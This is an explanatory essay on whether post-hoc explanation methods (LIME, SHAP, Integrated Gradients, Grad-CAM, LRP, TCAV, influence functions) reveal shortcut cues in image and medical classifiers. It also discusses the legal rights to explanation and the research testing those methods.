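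The classifier that used the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches, rather than a deep neural network. The deep network in the comparison used the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its predictions. The horse example nevertheless often appears in discussions of deep networks, including Delzer and Bender's introduction.

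Lapuschkin and colleagues found a different fault in the deep network. They had padded the borders of the photographs to make them square, and the network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue padding. Changing the padding strongly affected its answers. The researchers missed this when they inspected the heat maps by hand, and found it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups. A person may therefore miss a cue even when the heat map contains evidence of it.

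### What the law requires

People who want explanations for legal reasons usually have a different purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her little more than that it had weighted certain facts about her equally.

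According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This right exists mainly so that people can state their view of a decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

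The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when a doctor makes a diagnosis with a classifier's help. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers some decisions that people make using an AI system's output. It gives the affected person a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients but not diagnostic software in general. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

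In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available. A manufacturer can therefore follow them without being able to explain each of the device's decisions.

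A right to reasons serves a different purpose from a check for unintended cues. Suppose a bank tells a customer that it would have approved her loan if she had lived at a different address. She now knows what to dispute, but not whether addresses predict repayment among the bank's future customers. To find that out, someone would have to compare many decisions with what happened later. Unlike a reason given to a customer, a check for cues doesn't have to be concise or make sense to the person affected. The heat maps of horses were useful to researchers who could look through the dataset, but would mean little to somebody contesting one decision.

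### Should the model be readable instead?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts that people need to see a model's reasons but rejects post-hoc explanation as a way to show them. She argues that a separate explanation cannot match the black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

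An explanation may reproduce all of a classifier's predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again. The model might use only age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model, built to explain the first, could use race to imitate its predictions. Someone looking for unintended cues would then wrongly conclude that the original model used race.

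She also objects that heat maps show which part of an image a classifier uses but not how it uses that part. In one of her illustrations, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" is almost the same as the map for "flute" on the same picture. Showing only the map for the correct answer can make both the explanation and the classifier look better than they are.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments for and against explainability. In reply to the charge that explanations simplify too much, its table quotes a comparison with the ideal gas law, which is also a simplification but still helps people understand real gases. This is a fair answer to the claim that an explanation has to be perfect. But physicists know when the gas law fails, and a doctor looking at a heat map usually has no comparable knowledge of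 when the map is wrong.

Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read directly. She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples has three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences. It predicts new arrests in data from Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs. But COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so this comparison is weak evidence about deep networks.

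Her more general argument is about the *Rashomon set*, her name for all the models that fit a dataset about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. D'Amour and colleagues worried that training might return one of these models that relies on a shortcut, while Rudin argues that having many models lets people choose a better one. She presents this as a likely explanation, not a guarantee. A readable model can still use an unintended cue, as the asthma curve showed, but people can find the cue and remove it.

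This proposal is difficult to apply to images. A rule about three pixels would be short but useless, since no single pixel means anything. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article in *Science*, suggests that many approved medical devices may use black boxes because these seem to perform better on data such as images and genomes. It nevertheless warns against requiring post-hoc explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with text, for which a model with five to ten features would be unsuitable.

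Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition and that nobody has a clear definition of a readable image model, but she argues that a network can be built to reason in a way people can follow. She describes a network by Chen, Li and colleagues that learns prototypes, which are typical parts of training images, such as the head of a blue jay. For a new picture, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble each prototype. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities, Σ wₖsₖ, where sₖ is the similarity to prototype k and wₖ is its weight. The matching parts shown to the user are therefore part of the calculation rather than a later reconstruction. According to Rudin, these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, although harder to train.

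This answers part of the objection. If a prototype were the metal token on an X-ray, a radiologist would notice it immediately. But the network computes the similarities from features that people cannot interpret, so a user can see that two patches match without knowing in what way. Since most regions of an X-ray can reveal which hospital took it, a prototype could show ordinary lung tissue and match other images because they came from the same hospital.

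Rudin also proposes a rule that could apply without first settling this dispute. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could use a black box if a readable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. Either rule would make companies try a readable model, but both depend on a fair measure of performance, because a black box could score higher on an i.i.d. test by using a shortcut.

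### Should validation come first?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reject the fourth premise for decisions about individual patients. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors justified trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias at that level. They recommend thorough internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve those goals. Oakden-Rayner had helped to expose the chest-drain cue by testing subgroups of patients.

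Validation measures whether the classifier works and doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad reason. Performance tests, rather than explanations, also revealed most of the well-documented medical cues. Where a hospital has suitable data, testing the classifier on them is surely better than asking a doctor to judge it by its heat maps.

But the second and third premises also apply to validation. A new hospital may have too few labelled cases, and its data may contain the same cue, as with chest drains. Testing on subgroups can expose such a cue only if someone already suspects it. For asthma, even a subgroup test would show accurate predictions as long as the patients received their usual treatment. Someone would have to ask why the predicted risk was so low, and a readable model or a faithful explanation could prompt that question.

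*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanation in medicine while accepting some of the criticism as valid. The two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest, because explanations have more than one use. Ghassemi and colleagues object to relying on explanations when deciding about a particular patient. Researchers found the horse tag in a different setting, where they had time to study many images, look through the dataset and test their suspicion by editing photographs.

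## How do post-hoc explanation methods work?

The heat maps of horses and the word lists for newsgroup posts came from two different calculations. Each measures something narrower than the classifier's reason for its output, such as how much the output changes when part of the input is removed. People then treat the result as a reason, and whether they are right to do so depends on what the calculation measures.

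Most of these methods are *feature attributions*, which give each input feature or pixel a score for its contribution to the decision. Drawn over an image, the scores make a *saliency map*, usually coloured as a heat map. The two-feature classifier of cows and camels is small enough to check the methods by hand. After one training step, its score is proportional to

f(x) = x₁ + 4.5x₂

where x₁ is the intended feature (the animal's shape) and x₂ is the cue (the ground). A cow on grass (1 and 5) scores 23.5, while a cow on sand (1 and −5) scores −21.5, so the classifier calls it a camel. A cow on neutral ground, such as a concrete floor, has the values 1 and 0. Its score is 1, which is still positive, so the classifier gets it right.

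### LIME: hide parts of the input and fit a simple model

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs nothing from the classifier except its answers to new inputs. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, grey out a random set of patches in each, and record the classifier's output f(z) for each copy z.
3. Give each copy the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image x and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
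4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the output from the patches still visible, by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² with at most K patches.

The weights of the linear model are the explanation. For text, the program removes words instead of patches. Explaining one decision of a large image network took around ten minutes in 2016, because the network had to classify so many copies.

There are four possible copies of the cow on grass. The score is 23.5 with both features, 22.5 with only the ground, 1 with only the shape and 0 with neither. A linear model with a weight of 1 for the shape and 22.5 for the ground fits all four scores exactly, regardless of how much weight the program gives each copy.

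These weights describe how the classifier responds when parts of this one image are hidden. They don't describe its behaviour on other images, and they cover only the parts that the program hides. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No single patch is responsible, so a list of patches can't explain the decision. The overall look that a scanner gives an X-ray would cause the same problem. A linear model may also fit badly even for images close to the original, but the program can measure and report this error.

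### Shapley values and SHAP: share out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a decision as a sum, with a base value plus one term for each feature. They proposed choosing the terms by a rule from game theory, the *Shapley value*, which divides a team's winnings among its players. The features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it joins. Because that change can depend on who has already joined, the rule averages over all orders:

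φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. In the example, the shape adds 1 and the ground adds 22.5 in both possible orders. The averages are therefore again 1 and 22.5, so the cue gets about 96% of the credit.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only rule with three properties. The terms add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that its contribution grows or stays the same. That is a good argument for using Shapley values to divide up a score, but it doesn't show that an engineer needs a divided score.

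An exact calculation requires every subset of the features, which is about a million subsets for 20 features and too many to compute for the pixels of a photograph. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with different weights. A copy that keeps s of the M features gets the weight (M − 1)/[C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine counts 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five, whereas LIME gives the most weight only to copies close to the original.

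A network can't run with a feature missing, so f(S), the output when only the features in S are known, needs a definition. SHAP defines it as the average output over inputs that share the known features. In practice, programs often fill in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. An unintended cue is by definition correlated with the intended feature, so the two methods can give very different values of f(S).

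Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cows and camels, and the ground matches the animal in 95% of pictures. With independent filling, a feature's attribution in a linear model is its weight times its distance from its average, which gives 1 for the shape and 22.5 for the ground. But someone who knows only that the animal is a cow should expect the ground to have an average value of 4.5, and so a score of 1 + 4.5 × 4.5, or 21.25. SHAP's own definition credits the shape with this score when the shape is added first. The final attributions are then 10.7 for the shape and 12.8 for the ground, so the ground's share falls from 96% to 55% although the classifier is the same. Even if the classifier ignored the shape completely, the shape would get 10.1 of the 22.5 points. An engineer could easily take this as evidence that the network had learned what a cow looks like.

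### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to a feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes as that feature changes slightly. Computing it for all pixels takes one backward pass through the network, so the method needs access to the network's internals. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the shape and 4.5 for the ground, whatever the picture shows. It measures how the score would respond to further changes in a feature, not how much the feature has contributed to the score.

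In a deep network, the gradient varies from input to input and can be close to zero even for a feature that largely determines the output. Suppose the classifier turns its score into a probability by 1/(1 + exp(−f)). For the cow on grass, the probability of "cow" is within one ten-billionth of 1, and the gradient is practically zero for both features. The ground raises the score so much that a slight change to it barely changes the probability.

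Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this problem by starting from a *baseline*, a neutral input such as a black image. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of zero, the gradients in the example are constant, so the shape gets 1 × 1 = 1 and the ground gets 5 × 4.5 = 22.5. If the method is applied to the probability instead, which rises from 0.5 to almost 1 along the line, the shape gets 0.02 and the ground gets 0.48. The ground, which is the unintended cue, still gets 96% of the total.

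The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. They advise developers to check that the attributions still add up to this difference, and to use more points if they don't.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here because the score is linear, but they can disagree when features interact. Suppose the score is the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature half the credit, because neither has any effect until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

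They had hoped to avoid such subjectivity by deriving the method from axioms, since every experimental test they devised left it unclear whether the model or the explanation was at fault. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the claims that the method is unique. The paper gives four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of methods. Shapley values have also been proved unique, but from a different list of properties, so the axioms don't determine which method an engineer should use.

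### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on a layer inside a convolutional network. Such a layer produces many *feature maps*, grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. The method usually takes the last of these layers, where the patterns may be whole parts of an object and the grid still preserves their location. For a chosen class with score y, it computes

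αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)

The weight αₖ is the average gradient of the score over the Z cells of feature map Aₖ, so it estimates how much pattern k matters to the class. To produce the heat map L, the method adds up the feature maps with these weights, then applies the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves only evidence for the class.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A Grad-CAM map can therefore show that a network used the corner of an X-ray, but it can hardly show what in that corner mattered.

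Removing negative evidence can also hide a cue. Suppose the last layer has maps for the cow's shape, grass and sand, with weights of 1, 4.5 and −4.5 for "cow". The classifier calls the cow on sand a camel because of the sand. The sand contributes −22.5 to "cow", but the ReLU sets this to zero, so the map for "cow" highlights only the animal and looks like an ideal explanation. The map for "camel" would highlight the sand, but anyone who looks only at the map for the correct class will miss this.

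Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse maps, starts from the output and works backwards. Each neuron passes its share of the score to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically neuron i's activation times the connecting weight. No relevance is lost on the way to the pixels, so their scores add up to the output. For the cow on grass, the output of 23.5 splits into 1 and 22.5.

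LRP is a family of rules, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different ones in different layers. The basic rule gives a black pixel no relevance because its value is zero. For video games with black backgrounds, they therefore used a different rule in the lowest layer, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights. For the small image patches of the horse classifier, they used a "flat" rule, which distributes relevance equally.

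| Method | Cow on grass (shape, ground) | Cow on neutral ground (shape, ground) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 4.5 | 1, 4.5 |
| LIME, SHAP with independent features, Integrated Gradients, basic LRP | 1, 22.5 | 1, 0 |
| LRP, squared weights | 1.1, 22.4 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| LRP, flat | 11.75, 11.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. This is a fault if the explanation is meant to help someone predict the classifier's behaviour, because both networks then need the same explanation. But someone studying how each network computes its answer might reasonably expect the attributions to differ.

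### Choices that change the result

An attribution depends on the baseline with which the input is compared. For a picture of a cow on grass, if the baseline is grass without an animal (shape 0, ground 5), Integrated Gradients gives the shape 1 and the ground cue 0. If the baseline is the average cow in the training data (shape 1, ground 4.5), the shape gets 0 and the ground cue gets the entire attribution, 2.25. Both results correctly describe how the picture differs from its baseline.

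Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. They warn that a near-zero score isn't enough, because an adversarial image can also score near zero while containing patterns of its own. For photographs they suggest a black image, though they say random noise would also work.

A black baseline is harder to justify in medicine. A pixel that matches the baseline gets no attribution, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. On a chest X-ray, air is dark and a chest drain is bright, so the air of a pneumothorax could get almost no attribution even if the network had learned to recognise it, while the drain could get a lot.

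Methods that hide parts of the image involve a similar choice. Lundberg and Lee describe a version of LIME that replaces a patch with the average of the pixels around it. A patch of grass surrounded by grass would stay green, so the classifier's output would hardly change and the grass would get little credit. A grey patch removes the grass but makes the image unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that this alone may lower the score.

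Grad-CAM maps also depend on the choice of layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallow layers were much worse at distinguishing classes than maps from deep layers. A cue that the network detects early, such as a mark in the corner, might show up more sharply in a shallow layer's map, but that map would be less useful for identifying which class the mark supports.

### What a complete attribution cannot guarantee

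Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether people can use an attribution to infer how a model would respond if a feature changed. This is close to what an engineer wants to know about a watermark on an X-ray. Their theorem, which also appeared in a journal in 2024, covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Complete.** The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
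- **Linear.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. A model f with one feature shows the difficulty. Let t be the strength of a cue, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 1 in the image being explained. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves at other values of t.

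| Model | Attribution at t = 1 | Effect of a slightly stronger cue |
|---|---|---|
| f = t | 1 | Score rises |
| f = 2t up to t = 0.5, then 1 | 1 | None |
| f = 3t up to t = 0.5, then 2 − t | 1 | Score falls |
| f = 2t up to t = 0.5, then 2 − 2t | 0 | Score falls steeply |

The first three models have the same attribution but respond in three different ways. In the last one, the cue has zero attribution even though the score is very sensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, there are two models that differ in this way but have the same attribution, including when the models have many features. So if the user sees only the attribution, no way of interpreting it is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The sensitivity and specificity of any such test add up to at most 1, the same as for a coin toss.

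The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain functions like those in the table, as the set of neural networks is. The theorem concerns only guarantees that hold for every model in the set, so an attribution could still be informative about many of them.

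It doesn't apply to the classifier of cows and camels, which is linear, because attributions describe linear models correctly. It also doesn't rule out plain gradients, which are reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes. But the problem also arises in simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for curves of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

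They tested whether attributions are more reliable on real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether the size of an attribution could identify the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to random guessing.

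The image result is less of a problem for finding unintended cues than it sounds. The researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature and changed it by up to 10% of its range, whereas a tag covers hundreds of pixels and is either present or absent. An attribution could be useless for predicting the effect of small changes to single pixels and still point to the tag. Grouping pixels may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

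Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, they change the feature at random and check whether the output changes by more than a set amount. The chance of detecting a real dependence with n trials is 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, where ε is the smallest effect of interest, δ is the range of the change, and L limits how steeply the output can vary. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials detect a real dependence 92% of the time, and the test never reports one that doesn't exist. The number of trials required grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Testing ten pixels together takes about 20,000 trials, and the engineer still has to know which ten to test.

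### Counterfactuals, concepts and training examples

A *counterfactual explanation* is a minimally changed version of the input for which the model gives a different answer. The method searches the inputs that the model puts in another class for the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) from the original input x. Some versions need only the model's outputs, while others use its gradients to speed up the search.

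For the cow on grass, replacing the grass with sand changes the answer to "camel", while replacing the cow with a camel leaves the answer at "cow". These results show the shortcut more clearly than a score of 22.5. The first result shows only that one particular change is enough to change the answer. Other changes may work as well, and the method doesn't rank them.

The smallest change to an image's pixels that alters a classifier's prediction is usually an adversarial example, from which a person learns nothing. Counterfactual methods for images therefore have to search only among realistic images, often generated by a second network. If that network was trained on the same photographs as the classifier, it may replace the cow whenever it replaces the grass, and the counterfactual would hide the shortcut.

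Been Kim and colleagues introduced *concept activation vectors* in 2018 to describe a model in terms that people choose, such as "grass" or "stripes". Someone collects images that show the concept and others that don't. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by the activations they produce in one layer of the network, and the vector v perpendicular to its boundary is the direction of the concept. For an image x of the class in question, the sensitivity is

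S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the layer's activations and h is the rest of the network, up to the class score. The method, called TCAV, reports the share of the class's images for which S is positive, and repeats the procedure with different random images to check that the result isn't chance.

In the example, moving one unit in the "grass" direction raises the classifier's score by 4.5, and moving one unit in the "cow shape" direction raises it by 1. Both effects are positive for every picture, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 100%. The TCAV scores show that the classifier responds to grass, but not that grass matters more than shape. If most of the collected grass pictures also contain cows, the grass direction v will point partly towards cows. The most important limitation is that TCAV can only test for grass if somebody thinks of it first.

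Another kind of explanation ranks the training examples by their influence on a decision. Influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to deep networks in 2017, estimate how the loss on a test input would change if a training example counted slightly more. The estimate is −∇ℓ(test)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(train), where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that the training example helps reduce the test loss. For a network with millions of parameters, H has trillions of entries, so programs have to approximate it.

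*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses a measure that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the example, a training picture of a cow on grass has a cosine of −0.92 with a new picture of a cow on sand, so the method ranks it as harmful. The ranking doesn't identify the ground as the reason one picture of a cow would make another harder to recognise.

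Bacha and George therefore compute how strongly each pixel of the training image affects the cosine. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, their map highlights the person when the test image shows a person, and the dog when the test image shows a dog. Besides the network, their method needs the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished product may not have.

### Choosing the inputs, and SpRAy

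For the cow on neutral ground, most of the attribution methods give 1 to the shape and 0 to the ground. This is correct, since neutral ground contributes nothing to the score, but a person who sees only this explanation will conclude that the classifier recognises cows by their shape. The cow on grass reveals the cue, and the cow on sand reveals it even more clearly, because the ground receives −22.5 and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The choice of inputs therefore matters as much as the choice of method.

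Gradients, concept vectors and counterfactuals depend less on this choice because they use values that the picture doesn't have. For the cow on neutral ground, the smallest change that alters the answer lowers the shape value by 0.05 and the ground value by 0.21, so the counterfactual still points to the ground. This advantage is less reliable in a deep network, which may not respond at all to a small change in an empty corner, even if it would respond to a whole tag there.

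Although a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag, someone who looks at ten at random has an 11% chance of seeing no tag. If only 1% of the photographs had one, the chance would be 90%, and the person would have to look at about 300 photographs to reduce it to 5%. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a version of LIME that selects a few representative images whose explanations don't repeat each other, which makes better use of a person's time than a random sample.

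Lapuschkin and colleagues devised Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to search a whole dataset. It groups the images by their explanations instead of their content:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each map is to the others, and use spectral clustering to divide them into groups. This technique treats similar maps as linked and looks for sets with many links inside and few to the outside.
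4. Look at the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the links. A large jump between one eigenvalue and the next indicates that the maps form well-separated groups.
5. Show those groups to a person. A plot that places similar maps close together can help.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) improves the last step by drawing the plot from the coordinates the clustering has already computed, instead of from the original maps.

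For the horses, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used wooden hurdles and other surroundings of the sport. In the other two it used the source tag, with portrait images in one group and landscape images in the other. The tag probably produced two groups because the maps record where the relevance lies, and the tag's position depends on the image format. A cue that appears in a different place in every image, or one that covers the whole image, might therefore not form a group at all.

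SpRAy also works only if the images differ. If every cow in the dataset stood on grass, all the maps would look much alike and no group would stand out. If only a handful of cows stood on sand, they may be too few to form a separate group. Delzer and Bender report that when they used SpRAy to label images, it had difficulty with very unequal groups and with complex features.

A person still has to decide what each group means. Relying on the source tag is clearly a fault once someone notices it, but relying on the hurdles is harder to judge. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that the same classifier recognised ships mostly by the water in the lower half of the picture. Nearly all ships are on water, so an engineer could look at that group of maps and see nothing wrong.

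## Do explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspected?

An explanation can reveal an unsuspected cue only if the explanation depends on what the network has learned. A saliency method that merely traces outlines would produce much the same map for any network. Researchers could miss this because they often judged saliency maps by how convincing they looked, and a map that traced the outline of a bird seemed to show that the network had recognised the bird.

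### Maps from randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps for the same picture before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a method gives it much the same map as a properly trained network, the method can't show what a network has learned about the task.

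Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, still produced very similar pictures. The researchers first reported that randomising the weights had no effect on its pictures, but corrected this on the study's code page, *sanity checks saliency*.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. After researchers randomised several blocks of an ImageNet network, the outline of a bird was still visible in its map. The signs had changed so much that the rank correlation between the old and new scores was about zero. When the researchers ranked the pixels by the size of their scores alone, the two maps remained similar. Someone looking at a heat map that shows only the size of each score would hardly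 notice that the network had lost most of what it had learned.

This happens because the method multiplies the gradients by the input. With a black baseline, the black background around a white digit gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, so even random weights produce a speckled image of the digit. A metal token on an X-ray is also bright against a dark background, so it could stand out in the map of a network that doesn't use it.

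Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that involves no network. They explain this resemblance for a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout an even area but changes at an edge.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified reacted to randomised weights. This is reassuring, but the test sets a low standard, because a map can change completely when the weights are randomised and still fail to mark the cue that the trained network uses.

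### Cues planted in X-rays and dog photographs

To find out whether explanations expose a cue, researchers need networks whose cue they already know. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built such networks for three tasks: judging a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted a cue in the training images of one class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The cue was a small tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

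They then checked that each network used its cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had put in another class, added the cue, and measured the share that moved to the cue's class, which they call the *spurious score*. They counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

For feature attributions, the researchers compared maps using a similarity index on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones almost 0. They describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Their three measures correspond to different situations:

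- The engineer knows the cue and looks at an image that contains it. The faulty network's map should resemble an ideal map that marks only the cue.
- The engineer doesn't know the cue and has only images without it. If the maps of the faulty and the sound network look alike, nothing will alert the engineer.
- The image contains the cue, but the network is sound. If its map resembles the faulty network's map, the engineer may raise a false alarm. A variant compares the sound network's map with the ideal map of the cue.

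The values below are for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad is the average of the gradients over many noisy copies of an image.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tag** | | | | |
| Faulty network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound, images with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
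| Faulty and sound, images without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| **Blur** | | | | |
| Faulty network and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Faulty and sound, images with blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Faulty and sound, images without blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The maps marked the tag when a faulty network used it, but they also partly marked it when a sound network ignored it. With plain gradients, similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the sound one, a difference that an engineer looking at one map could easily miss. On the dog photographs, the order was reversed, with 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. Guided Backpropagation, which had done badly in the sanity checks, was the best at marking a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms.

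The maps failed to reveal blur even though the researchers knew what to look for. Their similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all tasks and methods, although adding the blur changed more than 85% of the faulty networks' answers. This failure matters for medicine because the overall look that a scanner gives an X-ray is probably closer to blur than to a tag.

The figures for images without the cue are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 means that the maps of the faulty and sound networks differ quite a lot, but two sound networks trained from different random seeds may also give different maps. An engineer with only one network also has no sound one to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't indicate a fault in this situation, which seems right in practice even if the similarity index doesn't prove it.

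The researchers also tested TCAV, the method based on chosen concepts. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the attributions. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results did not distinguish a faulty network from a sound one.

Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a decision, worked if the test image contained the cue. The top-ranked images then included more with the same cue. An engineer who didn't know about the cue could easily misread this list. One common measure of the list's quality is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image. The images with the cue all came from one class, so this share rose in the faulty networks and made them look better.

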